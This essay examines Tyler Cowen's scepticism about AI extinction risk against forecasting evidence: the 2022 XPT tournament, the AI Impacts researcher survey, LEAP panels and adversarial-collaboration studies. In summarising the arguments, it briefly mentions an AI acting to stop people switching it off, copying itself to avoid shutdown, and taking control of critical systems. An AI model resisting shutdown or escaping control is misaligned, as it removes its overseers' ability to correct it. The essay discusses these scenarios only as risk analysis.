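# Tyler Cowen on forecasting tournaments, expert surveys and markets as evidence about AI extinction risk

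## What did the forecasters and AI researchers estimate?

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, doubts that artificial intelligence (AI) is likely to destroy humanity. He often looks for outside evidence about the danger, above all in financial markets. Apart from markets, the main outside estimates come from a 2022 forecasting contest and a survey of January 2024. In the contest, the median skilled forecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at well under 1%. In the survey, the median AI researcher answered 5% to a looser question. Cowen's doubt looks fairly ordinary beside the contest estimate but harder to defend beside the survey's, so it matters how people arrived at each.

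### Superforecasters and the 2022 tournament

The idea of a superforecaster comes from research by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania. In the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock founded with Barbara Mellers and Don Moore, volunteers competed in US-government-funded forecasting tournaments. They gave probabilities for questions such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost, and the organisers scored them once the outcomes were known. A small group did much better than the rest over a year or two, and Tetlock called them superforecasters. Their questions looked about two years ahead at most, so nobody has a track record of forecasting as far ahead as 2100.

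In 2021 Tetlock and Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, applied for funding to ask forecasters much longer-range questions. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger explained that the widely quoted risk figures were one person's guesses, from a table in *The Precipice* by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. He and Tetlock wanted estimates from a large group using the same definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the resulting Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, with 169 participants.

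Summaries differ on how many of those 169 were superforecasters and how many were experts. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, yet lists 88 superforecasters as answering the AI questions. She almost certainly swapped the two totals, so the correct split would be 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Only about 30 of the experts specialized in AI. The others worked on nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change, or studied threats to human survival in general.

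The organisers recruited experts by writing to laboratories, think tanks and companies and by asking their contacts to pass on the invitation. About 500 people applied, and research assistants checked whether each was an expert in a specific topic. Karger calls the group a convenience sample and does not claim that it represents experts in general. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement.

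The contest had four stages:

- Each participant forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
- Superforecasters then worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and revised.
- The organisers merged these into mixed teams, whose members argued and revised again.
- Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and made any last changes.

Everyone answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. Participants also had to explain their reasons in writing, and together they wrote more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners got cash.

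Paying for accuracy was harder, because a bonus for forecasts about 2100 can't work when few participants will be alive to collect it. For the short-run questions, the Institute set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, using a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which people do best by stating the probability they really believe. On the short-run questions that had since resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate and both had underestimated AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

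The organisers used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a personal forecast, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and earned more the closer those predictions came. The organisers hoped that people trying to guess the view of a well-informed group would reason carefully about the question itself. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) found some evidence for this when they randomly assigned members of the public to one of three conditions on questions with checkable answers. People scored on predicting superforecasters did as well as people scored on what actually happened, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. But those were short-run questions, and it is unclear how far the result applies to events decades away.

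The Institute's headline figures are personal forecasts, but on the long-run questions participants were rewarded for their guesses about other people. Karger describes the personal forecasts as "unincentivised". It is therefore a stretch to say that people gave the numbers for 2100 with money at stake, although they were earning money for closely related answers.

### What the tournament found

The organisers spent about six months on definitions. They defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000, and catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The median estimates for 2100 were as follows.

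| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% (AI experts) |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% (all experts) |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% (all experts) |

Some accounts give 3.9% as the AI experts' estimate for extinction, but the Institute's table of medians gives 3%, as does Karger. Only 29 AI experts answered that question, so neither figure is very precise. A version of the study has since appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting*.

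The forecasts for earlier dates were far lower. Superforecasters put the risk of AI extinction at 0.0001%, or one in a million, by 2030 and 0.03% by 2050. The AI experts gave 0.02% and 1.1%. Nearly all of the risk the superforecasters estimated falls in the second half of the century, and it depends heavily on whether very capable AI arrives. Their median more than quadrupled in a later questionnaire that told them to assume human-level AI by 2070.

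Both groups still considered AI the most likely cause of extinction on the list. Superforecasters put nuclear war second, at 0.07%, while the nuclear experts gave it 0.5%. The two groups agreed on natural causes such as asteroids, which have a long historical record, and each gave them about 0.004%. This rules out the simplest explanation of the gap, that experts give higher numbers for everything. Superforecasters did, however, think nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe (4% versus 2.13%).

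The AI experts and superforecasters disagreed less about when advanced AI would arrive than about its effects. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. So most superforecasters expected advanced AI within a few decades but thought the world would adapt to it gradually.

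The written arguments fit this. According to Hadshar's summary, the less worried participants doubted that existing methods would scale to general intelligence, and pointed to a long history of failed predictions about AI. They also argued that killing everyone would be difficult, because millions of people live in remote places, an AI would gain little by hunting them down, and everyone else would fight back. The more worried participants replied that recent progress had exceeded predictions, that an AI might use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, that it might act first to prevent people from switching it off, and that it would need to succeed only once. They expected companies and governments to hand over control of critical systems for efficiency, while the less worried participants expected regulators to prevent this.

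*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2023, reported that these exchanges changed few minds, even among the most active participants. AI extinction was a partial exception, as the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3% between the first stage and the last, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. This roughly halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

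Karger puts little weight on even that much convergence. News during those months may have changed the experts' estimates, and about half of all the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, so any change over time is hard to interpret. Several participants also complained that slow, written exchanges with mostly anonymous teammates were a poor way to settle anything this complicated. Karger, who read the debates as they happened, thought some were excellent and others childish.

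### The survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, takes a simpler approach and asks large numbers of published machine-learning researchers what they expect. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the 2023 edition, which drew 2,778 participants, and published the results in January 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The survey starts from a defined population of published researchers, which is an advantage over the XPT's recruitment, as Karger says. Its weakness is a low response rate, about 17% in the 2022 edition, and researchers who worry about AI may well be more willing to respond.

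Grace and colleagues worded the extinction question four ways and gave each participant two of the versions. One version asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Across all four versions, most respondents put the chance of such an outcome at 5% or more, and between 38% and 51% put it at 10% or more.

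The survey's mean is higher than its median because a minority gave very high answers. If 80 people in a group of 100 say 5% and the other 20 say 61%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%, though nobody in the group believes anything near 16%. The survey's mean is more than forty times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, but much of that difference comes from using a mean for one group and a median for the other. The survey's median is about thirteen times the superforecasters' median.

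Even thirteen is an imperfect measure of disagreement, because the questions differ. The XPT question was about the population falling below 5,000 by 2100. The survey question just quoted has no deadline, and it also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. Anyone with consistent beliefs must therefore give the survey's event at least as high a probability as the tournament's, and perhaps a much higher one. This matters particularly for the superforecasters, since one of their main reasons for a low number was the difficulty of killing the last few thousand people, which is irrelevant to disempowerment. The AI experts' 3% in the XPT and the researchers' 5% in the survey could easily come from people with the same opinions.

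Karger and Josh Rosenberg, also of the Forecasting Research Institute, ran a follow-up project that shows how much the event and the deadline can matter. They brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. For the period up to 2100, the worried group put the risk at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. The organisers then asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of bad outcomes, which included AI halving the human population along with a large drop in wellbeing. On that question the estimates were much closer, with the worried group at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

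A survey's average also depends on who answers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event answered a question adapted from the survey wording above. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later under slightly different wording, so the comparison is weak evidence about which group is right. It does suggest how far self-selection might move a survey average.

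### Odds instead of percentages

Alongside the tournament, the XPT's organisers surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. The graduates' median estimates were 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause, both between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

The organisers then asked the same pool of people the question in a different form. They listed ten known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked respondents to fill in the X in "1-in-X". The median estimate fell to 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause. The AI estimate had been 2%, or 1 in 50, so it dropped by a factor of 600,000.

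The experiment changed both the format and the list of examples, so it cannot separate their effects. Karger thinks most people have no feel for the difference between 1% and one in a million, and that reference points should help. He tried this on Rodriguez during their interview, asking for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than one in a million, then moved to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000.

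But the examples may also bias people's answers towards the numbers on the list. When the organisers removed the smallest probabilities and asked the public again, several respondents chose the lowest one left. They may have meant only that the risk is very small, in which case neither the 2% nor the 1 in 30 million is a reliable estimate.

As of September 2024, the Institute had not run this test on superforecasters or experts. One of its employees, speaking personally, expected a weaker effect in both groups, because the experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. The superforecasters' estimate of one in a million for 2030 supports this, since it shows they were willing to use very small numbers when they thought them right. It is less certain that the effect would be weak among the AI experts. Even a hundredfold shift, tiny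 compared with the public's, would lower their estimate from 3% to 0.03%, well below the superforecasters' present figure.

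## What has Cowen said about forecasters and expert opinion?

It is hard to find any comment by Cowen that names the XPT or the AI Impacts surveys, but he has written and talked so much about AI that one may well exist. He has said a good deal about forecasting and expertise in general. He admires Tetlock, wants people who warn about AI to produce formal models, and thinks nobody can foresee where AI will lead. That last view is hard to reconcile with relying on anyone's estimate for 2100.

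### The interview with Tetlock

Cowen interviewed Tetlock on his podcast, Conversations with Tyler, in *Philip E. Tetlock on Forecasting and Foraging as a Fox (Ep. 93)* (2020), recorded that March, early in the coronavirus pandemic. He introduced Tetlock as one of the greatest social scientists in the world, then asked whether superforecasters know anything that markets don't. He pointed out that airline share prices already amounted to a forecast about the virus. He also said that if Tetlock had found techniques that the world lacked, sports-betting odds should have been visibly wrong before he published those techniques.

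Tetlock thought markets often came fairly close to being the best forecasting method available, but he would not call them the best. In his own comparisons, tournaments had usually done a little better than prediction markets. But those markets offered small prizes or none, so he did not consider the result decisive.

Cowen also wondered why epidemiologists should predict how much people would cut back on risky behaviour, when economists study how people respond to incentives. The same doubt applies to AI researchers, who know how the systems work but have no special training in how economies and governments will react. That is roughly where the two groups in the XPT disagreed most.

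Cowen's first question to Tetlock, by contrast, was whether the world would have been better off with a few more extreme people who were usually wrong but insisted on fearing the next pandemic. Tetlock answered that epidemiologists had been giving that warning for about 20 years, and that if they had inflated their probabilities to 30% or 50% a year, people would have stopped listening. Asking the question doesn't show that Cowen holds this view, but the view implies that AI pessimists can be useful even if their probabilities are far too high.

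Cowen also asked Tetlock whether forecasts to many decimal places were absurd. Tetlock thought three or four places would be absurd for geopolitical questions, since good forecasters could distinguish only about 10 to 15 levels of uncertainty. That is some reason not to take the second decimal place of the superforecasters' 0.38% very seriously.

### The March 2023 essay

During the same interview Cowen suggested that the world had become easier to predict. There had been no world war since 1945, and a forecaster who assumed economic growth of 2% to 4% would have done well since 1950. Three years later, in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), an essay on Marginal Revolution, he argued that this calm was ending. He wrote that nearly all living Americans had known only American dominance and had seen no radical technological change. He argued that AI would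 bring such change and that American dominance was under strain. The Free Press ran a nearly identical text as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*.

In the essay, Cowen argues mainly from history. When the printing press appeared, nobody had any real idea what it would bring. It helped make the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, and it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Cowen thinks people can imperfectly forecast the short-run effects of such inventions, but not their medium- or long-run effects. He therefore responds to predictions of AI catastrophe with "radical agnosticism". He considers every specific scenario fairly unlikely, and wrote that existential risk from AI is a distant possibility, like any other future people might imagine.

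He also claimed that people who reason about the future from a blank slate grow more pessimistic the longer they go on, because destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society holds together. The AI experts' median fell during the XPT, which counts slightly against this, though they were arguing with opponents rather than reasoning alone.

Cowen supports alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. But he wanted AI development to go ahead. He argued that the old stability was ending whatever anyone did, that international cooperation was not available, and that delay might hand the lead to China. He also expected AI to do considerably more good than harm, which is itself a long-run forecast.

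Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that since nobody can predict anything about a situation, it will be fine. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching, Alexander wrote, everyone would be radically uncertain and nobody would find that reassuring. He then tried to repair Cowen's argument and thought each attempt failed:

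- Cowen might mean that inventions have never wiped out humanity, so the starting estimate should be very low. But one could equally start from the dozen or so times that a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor in human ancestry, which Alexander says ended badly for the predecessor every time.
- He might mean that extinction is one possibility among a hundred. But the possibilities are not equally likely, and anyone could lower the risk on paper by thinking up more of them.
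- He might mean that an unproved danger counts as zero. Alexander compared this to early 2020, when doctors told people there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between humans.

Alexander put his own estimate of extinction from AI at 33% and asked Cowen whether "distant possibility" meant 33%, 1%, or the 5% to 10% that AI Impacts' survey suggested for the median AI researcher. Cowen does not seem to have answered with a number.

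I think Alexander overreaches in one place: he says that total uncertainty about a statement calls for a probability of 50%.

If every outcome gets equal probability, the probability of extinction depends on how one divides up the outcomes. With two outcomes, extinction and survival, each gets a half, but if permanent loss of control is listed separately, each gets a third. Alexander found the same flaw in counting scenarios. His main complaint still holds, because calling a danger distant is already a claim about its probability, and Cowen gave no argument for that claim beyond the difficulty of prediction.

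Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes mainly about AI, accepted Cowen's attitude for ordinary technologies but not for machines more intelligent than people. Such machines would be faster than humans, easy to copy and set to work on goals, and he expects them to take control of the future by default. On this view, survival is a specific scenario that requires many things to go right, and doom covers the broad range of other outcomes. Being agnostic about what will happen would then be a reason for more pessimism.

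Deciding which outcome counts as specific doesn't settle the argument for either side. Much depends on whether people can keep control of very capable systems. That is partly an engineering question, and the history Cowen cites is less relevant to it. An engineer in 1950 could have warned that a particular reactor might melt down without being able to predict what nuclear power would do to society.

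### Models, journals and persuasion

Cowen has also responded to the warnings by asking for a better case. New Savanna's *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023) reports that in April 2023 he wrote a post, with a title ending "Model this!", in response to a paper claiming that natural selection favours AIs over humans. He could not see why the paper's author found it so forceful. The next month, in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen shared EconTalk's summary of his views, which was that the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. In an interview that year, he complained that some 20 years of serious discussion had not produced a single model, and he invited the worriers to publish models so that others could examine the assumptions.

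Critics answered that models do exist. Economists have modelled growth after AI automates most work, and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the case for catastrophe into six steps. None of this work has been tested against a real catastrophe. Critics also doubted that one kind of model could cover the whole subject. Physicists can model a nuclear explosion in detail, but they have no equation for predicting whether a particular government will decide to build a bomb.

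In June 2023 Cowen applied a different test, asking whether people worried about AI risk had persuaded anyone outside their own circle. *Nature* had published an editorial dismissing talk of future AI disasters as a distraction from present harms. Cowen thought the dismissal was ridiculous, but he took its publication in *Nature* as a sign that the worriers had lost the public debate, and he hoped it would wake them up. But if *Nature* rejected the warnings for a bad reason, its rejection is very weak evidence about whether they are true.

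Cowen has also given a reason to discount the distress of inventors. He wrote in a newspaper column that a technology with benefits three times its costs can still have enormous costs, and that its inventor may sleep badly even though society gains. That is a fair point, but it does not address the technical arguments an inventor might offer.

In the Marginal Revolution post *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (June 2025), Cowen quoted at length from a critique of *AI 2027* by a physicist who blogs as titotal. *AI 2027* is a story by a group of forecasters about rapid AI progress, backed by a statistical model of when AI would outperform human programmers. Titotal pointed out that the forecasters had given about 40% probability to a curve that reaches infinity within a couple of years almost regardless of how capable AI is at the start. A simple alternative curve fitted the past data equally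 well but gave drastically different predictions. Cowen felt vindicated, writing that he had been calling for "traditional peer review and formal modeling" for years.

Mowshowitz drew the opposite conclusion. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, he conceded several of titotal's points, including that the forecasters had been too certain about important parameters. But he argued that the episode was peer review, done in public and faster than a journal could do it. At least one of the forecasters had already pushed his median date back a year because of events since publication. Mowshowitz also argued that people have to make decisions about AI now, so an imperfect estimate with its reasoning shown is better than none.

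Cowen's complaint has more merit than Mowshowitz allows, although journals do seem a poor fit for scenario forecasts that go out of date in months. Titotal had meant to ignore *AI 2027* and examined it only because it kept spreading, helped by a video with millions of views, so the scrutiny came after most of the audience had already seen it. Few readers could have checked the forecast themselves. In *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse*, the blogger dynomight guessed that it would take at least a couple of weeks to form a worthwhile opinion on the technical dispute. Anonymous peer review before publication spares readers that work.

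The errors titotal found concerned when AI would reach a certain level of skill. They weaken the case for a short timeline but don't show how dangerous such an AI would be.

### Cowen's forecast about AI forecasters

Cowen does make short-term predictions himself. On a 2025 episode of his podcast, he said that AI would match the best human forecasters within one to two years, while his guest, the election forecaster Nate Silver, said 10 to 15 years. That October, Cowen relayed on Marginal Revolution the Forecasting Research Institute's conclusion that its benchmark, ForecastBench, suggested he was more likely to be right. Tetlock had told him that the best guess for when AI would reach that level was probably some time in 2026.

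In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander judged the best human and AI forecasters too close to separate clearly by the summer of 2026, with AIs perhaps slightly ahead in finance and humans perhaps slightly ahead elsewhere. In the spring round of the Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions on current events, humans took the top two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third. A rougher calculation put the best AI systems at about 31 points on Metaculus's scale and its professional forecasters at 36, with the AIs gaining nearly a point a month. Cowen's two years end in 2027 and Silver's range begins in 2035, so Cowen's forecast was much better.

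AI forecasters make outside estimates very cheap. Alexander paid $8 and waited five minutes for an AI forecast, which put the chance of halving US respiratory infections by 2040 at 7%. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement between these estimates doesn't show that they are accurate, and nobody can score them until 2040.

Alexander also asked the two systems about a US-China treaty to slow AI development, a cause his movement is spending heavily on. They estimated its chances at 1% and 2.2%. He was shaken but still had hope, because the question was unlike those that forecasters have proved good at answering. Cowen could make much the same argument about forecasts of extinction by 2100.

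### Can a radical agnostic use these estimates?

In his 2023 essay, Cowen wrote that no one is good at predicting the long-run effects of radical technologies, and he made no exception for superforecasters. Taken literally, that claim rules out relying on their 0.38% estimate of AI extinction risk as much as on Alexander's 33%, so it would be inconsistent to quote the low figure while dismissing the high one. Cowen would also have to give up his own expectation that the good will outweigh the bad.

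The estimates can also be read, more generously, as evidence about the arguments. If the case that AI will almost certainly kill everyone were clear to anyone who followed it, then intelligent outsiders paid to study it for months should mostly have been persuaded, and in the XPT they were not. One can count this against confident predictions of doom without believing that 0.38%, or any other number, is correct. This reading also fits Cowen's approach, since he keeps asking whether the worriers can convince other people. The tournament meets half of his 2025 demand, because a version of it appeared in a journal, but it contains no formal model.

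Cowen does not reject collective expert judgement altogether. The Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now* lists him among hundreds of signatories to a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, bringing great wealth and large-scale job losses. The statement says only that this may happen, so an agnostic could sign it.

The generous reading also creates a problem for Cowen. The sceptics had the same months to persuade the AI experts, who still put the risk at 3% at the end. If failing to persuade the other side is a reason to doubt confident predictions of doom, it is also a reason to doubt confident dismissals, so the estimates can't support calling extinction a distant possibility if that means it isn't worth worrying about. Many people would want great caution at a 3% risk, or even at 1%. To justify going ahead anyway, Cowen has to rely on his other claims, that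 the old stability is ending regardless and that slowing down would mostly help China, which extinction forecasts can't settle.

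## Do the superforecasters' low numbers deserve extra weight?

The AI experts' 3% is awkward for anyone who wants to call extinction a distant possibility, and the obvious response is to give the superforecasters' 0.38% more weight. There is a decent case for doing so, but it is more persuasive against people who think doom is nearly certain than as a reason to prefer 0.38% to 3%. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions quite unlike this one, and their record on AI so far is poor. The people who have argued about this are mostly forecasters, AI researchers and Forecasting Research Institute staff, and none of them seems to have been addressing Cowen.

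### The case for deferring to them

According to the research summary in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, subject-matter experts often forecast poorly even in their own field, while superforecasters consistently beat the crowd. According to the same summary, though, skill in one domain does not necessarily carry over to another.

The AI experts may also have been unusually worried, since far more of them than of the superforecasters had been to effective altruism meetups. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, describe a broader bias. People often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues then reinforce the belief. Anyone who thinks a technology is that powerful may reasonably fear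 that it will go badly. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters have a milder version of this bias, because the forecasting community also overlaps with effective altruism.

Another argument in online discussion of the tournament was that a rogue AI would have to win some kind of struggle against humanity to kill everyone, so the forecast is partly about war and politics. This is close to Cowen's doubt about epidemiologists. Others replied that expertise matters more in AI than in geopolitics, because most people have followed world affairs all their lives, and wars and elections have precedents that a forecaster can count. Both points seem right. Political judgement helps in guessing how governments would respond to a dangerous AI, but much less in guessing whether engineers could have kept it under control.

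The tournament's scoring also offers some support. The participants who best predicted other people's answers gave the lowest probabilities of AI disaster, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the probability of extinction at 0.088%. This would be good evidence if people who are good at predicting others' answers were also more accurate about 2100, but nobody has shown that they are. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, who are a small community and talk to each other a lot.

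### How the 2022 forecasts have held up

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the organisers published the scores in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of the AI questions concerned three standard tests (MATH for competition mathematics, MMLU for general knowledge and QuALITY for understanding long texts) and the first gold medal for an AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These are the probabilities the two groups gave to what happened.

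| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off every time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Between 2021 and 2023, superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated scores on AI tests by more than any other group did. In the second year, the machine-learning researchers had corrected their forecasts, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

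The experts did worse on green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on climate technology and less accurate on AI. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

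The Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about each long-term risk, including AI, and none was statistically significant. So the missed forecasts about AI don't show that the worried participants were right about extinction, but they do weaken one of the sceptics' main reasons for not worrying, which was doubt that existing methods would keep improving.

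### What the same kind of people expect now

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the spring 2026 round, which defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an affordable system that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if so, expected this by 2047. The experts' median forecasts were 80% and 2050.

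This is a big change from 2022, when superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 in a questionnaire after the tournament. Some of the change may come from different definitions of AGI. But the panel also answered the same question twice, nine months apart, rating AI's importance in 2040 on a ten-point scale. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the gap. So the superforecasters have been moving towards the experts, at least on how much AI will matter.

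Even the experts may be underestimating the pace of AI progress. In the spring 2026 round, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR had measured just over three hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence is imminent.

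The LEAP experts, though, think an AI catastrophe is less likely than the tournament's AI experts did. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a round that closed in June 2026, in which the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined much as in the tournament, at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. *Introducing LEAP* gives the experts' average probabilities for those scenarios as 28% and 23%. If the risk in the middling scenario is between 2% and 10%, the overall figure is roughly 4% to 8%, compared with 12% from the tournament's AI experts. LEAP recruits from a wider field, including economists and policy researchers, so its lower figure supports the suspicion that the 2022 experts were unusually worried.

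The Institute's summary gives no superforecaster median for that question, but it does give one for a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The superforecasters' median was 70%, above the experts' 62%, so they don't give low probabilities to every bad outcome involving AI.

Low thresholds like this also explain some alarming headlines. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. But *Prioritizing risks from AI* explains that "catastrophe" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction.

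### If human-level AI comes sooner

The 2022 questionnaire also shows how much the superforecasters' low number depended on late arrival dates. Among the 78 who answered it, the median risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%, lower than the 0.38% for all superforecasters. When the organisers told them to assume AGI by 2070, it rose to 1%. (Quadrupling the headline 0.38% would give something above 1.5%, but 1% is what they said.)

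If one person held all of those median views, a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 with a 1% risk in that case would contribute 0.13 percentage points to the total of 0.225. The other 0.095 points would have to come from the 87% of futures without AGI by then, which implies a risk of about 0.11% in those futures.

The LEAP experts' answers imply about a 60% chance of AGI by 2065. Replacing 13% with 60% and changing nothing else gives 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 0.11%, or about 0.64%, nearly three times the original figure. Even a reader who is certain of AGI by 2070 would reach only 1%.

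So shorter timelines raise the superforecasters' estimate a good deal, but it stays below that of the experts who answered the same questionnaire, which rose from 2% to 6%. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how dangerous AGI would be once it existed. The superforecasters' 1% may still be too low for someone who expects AGI very soon, since superforecasters who doubted it would come by 2070 were probably not picturing it in the 2030s, with little time to prepare.

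### Would more argument have moved them?

Some participants thought the forecasters in the tournament had barely engaged with AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, complained that the organisers had spread the debate over 59 questions instead of concentrating on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would pass human level. He wrote that many superforecasters suspected recent progress was the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and that he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Another participant said that only about a third of his group had joined the discussion. A different participant instead criticised the worried side, saying that most of them had a shallow understanding of machine learning.

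The Institute's follow-up project addressed much of this. Rosenberg, Karger, Hadshar and colleagues describe how eleven sceptics (nine of them superforecasters) and eleven worried experts spent eight weeks in the spring of 2023 reading, writing and talking by video. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. By the end, each side could summarize the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse with no recovery, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, and three of the six who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public were now paying to AI. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025) later presented the work in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

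The sceptics moved by only 0.02 percentage points, compared with five for the worried group, mostly because they started so low, so the difference is not good evidence that they were more stubborn. They raised their odds by about a fifth and the worried group cut theirs by a quarter, so neither side was much persuaded by the other's case.

Both sides saw a roughly 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. They said they would revise their views in response to demonstrations, such as METR finding that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Whether METR would find this was one of the most useful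 questions the organisers identified, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* disagreed about what the result meant. David Mathers, a superforecaster who had worked on the original tournament, thought that when a long, informal argument fails to persuade careful people who have studied it for hours, others should trust it less. Alex Lawsen, who took part in the project, objected that the organisers had chosen these superforecasters precisely because they were sceptical. He added that several of the worried participants had forecasting records at least as good as theirs. Ted Sanders, one of the two domain experts on the sceptical side, replied that the sceptics could still have raised their estimates by a few points if they had found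 flaws in their earlier thinking.

Lawsen's objection is reasonable, because people chosen for an extreme view may also be the hardest to persuade. But Mathers fairly pointed out that nobody had picked the tournament's superforecasters for their views on AI, and they hadn't moved towards the experts either. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that superforecasters give low numbers only because they haven't heard the arguments, though again neither side persuaded the other.

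### Other good forecasters gave much higher figures

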